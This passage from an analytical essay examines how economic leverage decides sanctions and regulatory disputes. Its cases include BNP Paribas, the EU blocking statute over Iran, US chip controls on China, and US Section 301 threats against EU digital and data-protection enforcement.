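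In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to processing billions of dollars of payments for clients under American sanctions. The total penalty was $8.97 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*, the plea agreement required the bank to forfeit more than $8.8 billion and pay a $140 million fine. Firstpost reported that the clients were in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and that regulators also barred the bank from certain dollar transactions for a year.

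The penalty was more than the bank's 2013 profit, and more than all the fines that Ireland's DPA had imposed by September 2026. France's president, François Hollande, called the sum disproportionate, and much of the business had been legal in Europe.

BNP Paribas didn't take the case through years of appeals. Banks settle most international dollar payments through New York, which brought the transactions under American jurisdiction and gave American officials power over dollar payments the bank couldn't do without. Because of that link, lawyers usually class the case as a breach of ordinary American sanctions rather than secondary sanctions, which strictly speaking need no connection to the United States. In the model's terms, *p* was close to 1 and the bank's future business in dollars was worth far more than the penalty.

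### European firms and Iran after 2018

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and by November the United States had restored its sanctions, including secondary ones. The EU still supported the agreement, and in August 2018 it extended its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, to cover the restored sanctions. Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions* (2022) explains that the statute protects people and companies in the EU from certain foreign laws with extraterritorial reach, and that Article 5 forbids them to comply with those laws. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply, and can sue for its losses.

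Most of the big European companies in Iran left, as American law required, even though EU law forbade them to leave for that reason.

The oil company Total gave up its share of an Iranian gas project. It had explained in May that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing and that it had over 10 billion dollars invested in the United States, while it had spent less than 40 million euros on the project. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected several Iranian banks. PSA, the maker of Peugeot cars, also pulled out of Iran, although it had sold about 445,000 vehicles there in 2017 and no cars in the United States. It hoped to sell to Americans again, and it needed banks that could not risk angering the US government.

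Britain, France and Germany set up a company in 2019 to handle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before they closed it in 2023.

Firms could get round the blocking statute fairly easily. Under the Commission's own guidance, they were free to decide whether to do business in Iran, so a company could leave for "commercial reasons" as long as it didn't mention the sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in *Bank Melli Iran* (C-124/20). Bank Melli is an Iranian state-owned bank with a German branch, and the United States had put it back on its sanctions list (Mayer Brown, 2021). In November 2018 Telekom Deutschland cancelled the branch's telephone and internet contracts without giving a reason. The bank sued, arguing that Telekom was obeying American law.

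The Hamburg court hearing the case doubted that the statute was fair to Telekom. According to Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20, Bank Melli Iran*, the court thought that neither the right to compensation nor the Commission's permission, which is hard to get, made up for the risk of loss.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021), issued on December 21, held that the EU's ban on complying with certain American sanctions applies even when no American authority has ordered a company to do anything. A private party such as Bank Melli can rely on the ban in a civil case. A company may cancel a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it did so to obey the sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. The most important limit is that a national court can't undo the cancellation if that would cause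 the company disproportionate economic loss.

Deutsche Telekom, the parent company, earned about half its revenue, roughly 36 billion euros a year, in the United States. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the blocking statute was 500,000 euros. At any reasonable profit margin, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the American business would have had a higher expected cost than a certain fine of that size. The court's limit also builds American leverage into EU law, since the more a company stands to lose in the United States, the better its excuse for obeying American sanctions.

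This is about as direct a test of leverage as exists, because the same firms received opposite orders about the same business. The United States won because it made the bigger threat, even though Europe's market mattered at least as much as America's to Total, PSA and many other companies that left. The EU lost because it backed its order with only small fines and was never going to shut its own companies out of Europe, whereas the firms believed that the United States would cut them off.

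The sanctions were less successful against Iran itself. Iran began breaching the agreement in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than the agreement's limit of 3.67%. American pressure had changed the conduct of hundreds of European managers within months, but it did not produce the intended new agreement.

### American chips for China

The most important embargo for technology firms today is the US embargo on advanced chips for China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for training and running AI, and of the machines for making them. Pape would call this a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary critical goods to slow its military progress. He doesn't count such measures as sanctions, because the target can't end them by making concessions.

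Chinese companies have found several ways round the controls. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, sold China a slower version, the H800, until the United States banned that too in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Other companies smuggled chips in, though little is known about how many. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in the previous year, with 140,000 as its middle figure.

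Renting chips abroad was simpler and didn't require bringing any into China. A lab in Beijing could use Nvidia chips in another country over the internet. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule affects foreign data centres much as secondary sanctions affect banks, since an owner who wants American chips has to be careful about Chinese customers.

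The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

The older controls seem to have left China short of computing power. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's chips use more energy for the same work. Chinese firms are adapting, as Iran's farmers did. TechNode reported in December 2026 that DeepSeek said it was already running substantial live traffic for one of its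 models on Huawei's newest chips. The controls have probably sped up that shift by guaranteeing Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

The embargo also costs American companies sales, and the American government has wavered. It stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip made for China, in April 2025 and relented in July. That December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. A year later Congress was considering tighter controls.

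The US chip embargo does not require China to change a policy, so a count of concessions would score it as a failure even if it delayed Chinese military AI by years. Similarly, if a data-protection authority only wants a firm to stop handling residents' data, shutting the firm out may be enough, whatever the firm thinks of the law. But this works only if the government controls what it is trying to withhold. The United States can withhold chips because American companies design them, but no European regulator can withhold the photographs that Clearview collects, because they are on public web pages.

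## When the firm's home government retaliates

The United States uses its control of chips and dollars against adversaries, but it can also use trade to protect American firms from regulators in allied countries. Even if a European regulator has enough leverage over Google, its government may still have to worry that the American government will retaliate against European carmakers.

The earlier model gave the regulator nothing to lose. Suppose that enforcing a rule is worth *G* to the regulator's country, and that the firm's home government retaliates with probability *r*, causing a loss of *L*. Enforcement then benefits the country only if

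*G* > *r* × *L*

The loss from a retaliatory tariff doesn't depend on the firm's stake in the market. In 2024 the EU sold about 530 billion euros' worth of goods to the United States. One extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would come to about 5 billion euros a year, shared between American buyers and European sellers. If the sellers bore only a fifth of it, they would lose about a billion euros a year, more than the 890 million euros that the European Commission fined Google in July 2026. A government that cared only about money wouldn't risk the tariff to collect the fine. The rule behind the fine may be worth much more to it, but the rule's value is hard to estimate.

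Firms know that their home government may retaliate on their behalf. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would work with President Trump to push back on governments that go after American companies.

### How Section 301 works

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the government punish foreign practices that it considers unfair to American commerce. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) runs the procedure, and USTR (2026) describes its early steps in opening a case about German drug prices. The whole sequence goes roughly like this:

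1. A company or trade group petitions USTR to investigate, or USTR starts a case itself, after taking advice from a committee of officials from several departments.
2. USTR asks the foreign government for consultations.
3. Anyone interested can send written comments, ask to testify at a public hearing and file rebuttals.
4. USTR decides, normally within a year, whether the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and whether it burdens or restricts American commerce.
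5. If so, USTR proposes a response, takes comments on it, and can then impose tariffs on goods or fees and restrictions on services.

The legal test for retaliating under Section 301 is easy to meet. A practice can be "unreasonable" without breaking any treaty, and the U.S. Trade Representative needn't show serious injury, according to *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The EU could challenge the resulting tariffs at the WTO, but the United States could block an adverse ruling.

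Section 301 became more important in early 2026, after the US Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs Trump imposed under an emergency law. Bloomberg Government's *US Starts Trade Probe Into China, EU as Trump Revives Duties* (2026) explains that a president needs a Section 301 investigation to impose duties on his own authority against specific countries he accuses of unfair trade.

Retaliation can be quick. USTR opened a case about goods made with forced labour on March 12, 2026, and the White House announced tariffs on more than 60 countries 19 weeks later, on July 23. A case about excess manufacturing capacity, opened on March 11, took longer. Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026) lists a comment deadline of April 15 and hearings from May 5, but USTR did not reach its findings until late November.

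The law has a mixed record on technology. In 2019 France introduced a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies. USTR found the tax discriminatory and in July 2020 announced 25% duties on $1.3 billion of French goods, such as handbags and cosmetics. It suspended the duties in January 2021 before collecting any, and France kept the tax.

### The threats of 2025 and 2026

The table lists the main steps in the recent dispute and the European rules that each one concerned.

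| Date | What happened | Rules involved |
|---|---|---|
| February 21, 2025 | Trump signs a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign measures against American technology firms | Digital taxes, fines, platform rules, limits on data flows |
| September 5, 2025 | Trump threatens a Section 301 case over the Commission's 2.95 billion euro fine on Google | Competition law |
| December 16, 2025 | USTR threatens European service companies by name | Taxes, lawsuits, fines and directives in general |
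| December 23, 2025 | The State Department announces visa bans on five Europeans | Platform regulation and online speech |
| July 23, 2026 | The Commission fines Google 890 million euros | Digital Markets Act (DMA) |
| July 24, 2026 | Trump announces a Section 301 investigation of the EU | Mainly competition and DMA fines |
| September 21, 2026 | Ireland's DPC fines Google 403 million euros | GDPR |
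| October 2026 | The United States ties lower steel tariffs to softer enforcement | DMA |

The US expected its July 2025 trade deal with the EU to bring softer enforcement. That December, Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said he was "disappointed" that it hadn't, according to Semafor's *US 'disappointed' with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025). The European Commission had just fined X and opened competition investigations into Alphabet and Meta over their use of AI.

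On December 16, USTR threatened more than tariffs, saying that American law permits "fees or restrictions on foreign services". Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists some of the companies USTR named, including the delivery firm DHL, the software maker SAP and the French AI company Mistral. Bloomberg News' *US Threatens to Strike Back Against EU Firms for Digital Tax* adds Spotify and Siemens. None of these companies was responsible for the Google fine or the DMA. Tariffs can't do much to a company like Spotify, which ships nothing across a border, but a fee on its American subscriptions could hurt it.

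A week later the State Department barred five people from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. The best known was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The others ran organisations that campaign against online hatred and disinformation, and none of the five was a DPA official.

In July 2026, 25 members of Congress wrote to Trump asking for trade investigations into Europe's technology rules, as Foo (2026) reported on July 21 in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*. Two days later the Commission fined Google for two breaches of the DMA in its search service and its app store, Google Play (TrendForce, *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU*, 2026). Trump responded the next day that the EU's penalties on American companies "will be entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff.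 Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, quote a Google spokesman thanking the administration for its engagement.

### Whether the investigation has begun

Trump described his post as notice of an immediate investigation, but to start the procedure USTR has to open a case and ask the EU for consultations. It doesn't appear to have done so by early December 2026. If it had opened a case on July 24 and moved as fast as it did on forced labour, it would have reached tariffs by December 4.

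The dispute continues, though. On October 22 Penfrat (2026), a digital-rights campaigner in Brussels, quoted a POLITICO report that the Trump administration had again warned the EU that it would not lower tariffs on steel and some other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA. An unopened case may suit the Americans better than an open one, because it has no timetable and they can raise it at every meeting.

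In a separate case in late November 2026, USTR (2026) determined that 14 economies, including the EU, China, Japan and Switzerland, had unreasonable practices relating to excess manufacturing capacity. Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026) says the proposed tariffs would apply to some of their goods. The Commission had already rejected the overcapacity accusation in March. The case has no legal connection to technology fines, but the October warning shows how little that matters in a negotiation. Once a tariff exists for any reason, the United States can offer to lower it in return for something else.

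### Why the threats mostly missed data protection

The threats concentrated on taxes, competition fines and platform rules. In September 2025 the French DPA, the CNIL, fined Google 325 million euros over advertisements in Gmail and cookies. Two days later Trump threatened a trade case, citing a fine from the Commission instead. That fine was nine times as large, which may be why he cited it. But a month after Ireland fined Google in September 2026, the US warned EU capitals about the DMA, according to POLITICO.

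One likely reason is that the Commission both enforces the DMA and negotiates the EU's trade deals, so an American negotiator can ask it directly for lighter enforcement. Article 52 of the GDPR, by contrast, requires DPAs to act with complete independence and forbids them to take instructions from anyone, so the Commission couldn't promise in a trade deal that the Irish DPC would go easy on Google.

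This protection has limits. In a February 2025 memorandum, Trump complained about foreign limits on cross-border data flows, which are largely data-protection rules. The DMA also overlaps with the GDPR. If American pressure weakened the DMA, Meta would have less reason to keep the free, lower-tracking option that the Commission obtained.

### Whether European enforcement softened

Critics think the Commission did hold back. *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* (2026), a brief from the Italian international affairs institute IAI, reports their claim that the pattern of DMA enforcement shifted after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that the Commission now treats enforcement as a way of managing trade. There is some direct evidence of this. In early September 2025, press reports said that the EU's trade commissioner had held up a large competition fine on Google while the Americans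 were deciding whether to lower tariffs on European cars. The Commission issued the fine within days, so he seems to have affected its timing more than its substance.

The fines are far below the limit. The DMA allows up to 10% of worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent Alphabet would be about 40 billion dollars. The July fine was about 1 billion dollars, or 2.5% of the maximum. But the Commission's first DMA fines, on Apple and Meta in April 2025, were only about 1.5% of the maximum. If anything, the Commission became a little tougher as the threats intensified, though the April fines already came two months after Trump's memorandum.

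Other evidence suggests that enforcement continued. EU competition investigations and fines rose in 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Key EU Competition Law Developments*. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* records that the Commission opened a new DMA case against Alphabet on November 13, 2025, two months after Trump's threat. In October 2026 the Americans were still asking for softer enforcement, which suggests the EU hadn't softened it as much as they wanted.

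Ireland is a harder test because it has so much to lose. It exported about 73 billion euros' worth of goods to the United States in 2024, nearly a third of its total goods exports, and many of its best-paid jobs are with American firms. The DPC still fined Google two months after Trump's announcement. This is good evidence that the threat didn't stop a nearly finished case, but weaker evidence about cases that haven't started. If the DPC felt pressure, it would probably open fewer inquiries into American companies. Because its inquiries take about three years, the change wouldn't show up in its fines until about 2029.

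### The digital omnibus

Europe is also considering changes to the GDPR itself. The Commission proposed them in its digital omnibus on November 19, 2025, between Trump's September threat and USTR's December one. Data would count as personal only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the person, so the GDPR might cover the same file at one company and not at another. AI developers could rely on "legitimate interests" to train on personal data. Firms would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach to a DPA, and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk to people. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data-protection supervisor advised against the narrower definition of personal data.

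This may be a concession to the United States. The timing looks suspicious, and American companies, which train most of the leading AI models available in Europe, would gain a lot from it. The officials Semafor quotes answered American complaints by pointing to rules they had begun to delay or ease.

The other reading, which seems better, is that Europeans wanted the omnibus for their own reasons. In his report on European competitiveness, published in September 2024, two months before Trump's election, Mario Draghi blamed the EU's data rules, among much else, for holding back its companies. He also called for "strong enforcement" of the DMA, as ITIF complains. The omnibus follows him on both points, loosening the GDPR and leaving the DMA alone. A package designed to please Washington would have done nearly the opposite. American pressure may still have made the proposal easier to sell to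 governments worried about tariffs, but there is little evidence either way.

### Canada, South Korea and Brazil

Canada gave way to American pressure over a tax. From June 30, 2025, large digital companies were due to pay 3% of certain revenue from Canadian users, backdated to 2022, and American companies expected a first bill of about 2 billion US dollars. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on June 27. On June 29, hours before the money was due, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. Its parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise 7.2 billion Canadian dollars over five years, but Canada sells about three-quarters of its exported goods to the United States, so *L* was very large.

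The talks resumed, but Canada got little for its concession. On August 1 Trump raised tariffs on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%. In October he broke off the talks again over a television advertisement.

Threats seem to work better against new measures than old ones. In April 2026 Greer told reporters that France had held off on raising its digital tax to 6%, and he took some of the credit (The Korea Times, 2026). France kept its existing 3% tax. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

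South Korea, whose economy is smaller than Canada's, faces a dispute much closer to data protection. In November 2025 Coupang, an online retailer, disclosed a breach affecting about 33.7 million customer accounts. Coupang is legally an American company, but nearly all its customers, warehouses and revenue are in South Korea, so in the model's terms few firms could be more exposed to a regulator. Korean authorities investigated, and in January 2026 two of Coupang's American investors asked USTR to open a Section 301 case against South Korea over its treatment of the company. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* still listed the request only as a petition that spring.

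The American government has kept up the pressure in other ways. South Korea had agreed in a joint fact sheet not to use digital laws in a discriminatory way, and in an April 2026 transcript, IELP Blog's *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026), Greer talks of "holding their feet to the fire". South Korea has a good answer to the charge of discrimination, at least on data breaches, because in August 2025 its DPA, the PIPC, fined SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, about 135 billion won (97 million dollars) over a breach. A DPA that has fined a major domestic company for a breach is in a much stronger position when a foreign government complains about similar fines.

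Brazil didn't give way when the United States put a 50% tariff on many of its goods in July 2025 and sanctioned Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who had blocked X the year before. Trump objected to the court's orders against American platforms and, above all, to the prosecution of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro. The Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro that September. In November the United States dropped the extra tariff on coffee and beef, which American shoppers had been paying for, and in December it lifted the sanctions on Moraes. Brazil sells only about 12% of its exports to the United States, so it had less to lose than Canada. Judges also made the decisions Trump objected to, and they are harder to bargain with than a finance minister. USTR later took Section 301 action against Brazil, and in November 2026 it was inviting comments on changes to that action.

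### The case for retaliation

ITIF makes the most detailed argument for using Section 301 against the EU. Its funders have included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which the DMA regulates. It is therefore not a neutral source, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", firms that have a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and either annual EU turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros or a market value of at least 75 billion. ITIF says the EU chose these thresholds to catch American firms, and it counts five of the seven gatekeepers as American. It counts Booking.com as European, but the parent company is in Connecticut, so arguably six are American. The Commission doesn't have to show that a gatekeeper dominates its market or that its conduct did any harm, and the firm can't defend itself by showing that the conduct helped competition.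 Other countries are copying the law, which multiplies the cost. ITIF would prefer a negotiated solution, with Section 301 as a last resort.

The Commission has consistently rejected the charge of discrimination (Stanciuc 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*), and European officials say they are only applying existing rules. Most very large platforms are American, so a rule that applies to very large platforms will mostly catch American ones. That is a fair reply to the objection about how many gatekeepers are American, but it doesn't answer the complaint that firms can't defend their conduct on its merits.

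Critics cite similar figures in data protection. Eight of the ten largest GDPR fines went to American companies, and the other two to TikTok. But the GDPR applies to every business in Europe, including local dentists, and has no size threshold that could have been set to target Google. The fines are large because the companies' turnovers are large. To show discrimination, a critic would need to find a European firm of similar size that did the same things and was treated more leniently, and there are few candidates.

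ITIF itself is wary of retaliation. After Trump's July announcement, it predicted selective measures, such as tariffs on luxury goods or taxes aimed at particular European companies, because blanket tariffs would harm American producers. Retaliation also harms the country that imposes it, which keeps *r* below 1.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. An offer to lower steel tariffs only if the EU softens its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act seems to fit that description closely.

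The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument takes time to use. The Commission has up to four months to examine the case. National governments then decide whether coercion exists, by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU must try to settle the matter through talks. If that fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures, which may include tariffs, limits on foreign companies' access to public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment and intellectual property rights.

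The power over services matters most. According to ITIF, the United States exported more than $191 billion of digitally deliverable services to the EU in 2022 and had a surplus of $104 billion in them. It would therefore have more to lose in a fight over services than in one over cars or steel, where Europe has the surplus.

The EU doesn't appear to have used the instrument by early December 2026. Governments disagree about it because Germany, Ireland and Italy sell a great deal to the United States. Four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population between them can block its use. Many governments also depend on American weapons and intelligence, for themselves and for Ukraine. Restricting American services would hurt Europeans directly because, according to ITIF, American technology runs roughly 90% of Europe's cloud infrastructure.

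The instrument's supporters say that it works by deterrence, so the EU shouldn't need to use it. Their best evidence is from January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland. President Emmanuel Macron of France called for the instrument's use, and Trump dropped the threat within days. But financial markets had also fallen sharply, and the two sides had begun talking about Greenland's security, so it's hard to say how much the instrument contributed. It didn't deter the threats over technology, which continued all year. American duties on steel and aluminium had reached 50% by December 1, when Euronews published *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026).
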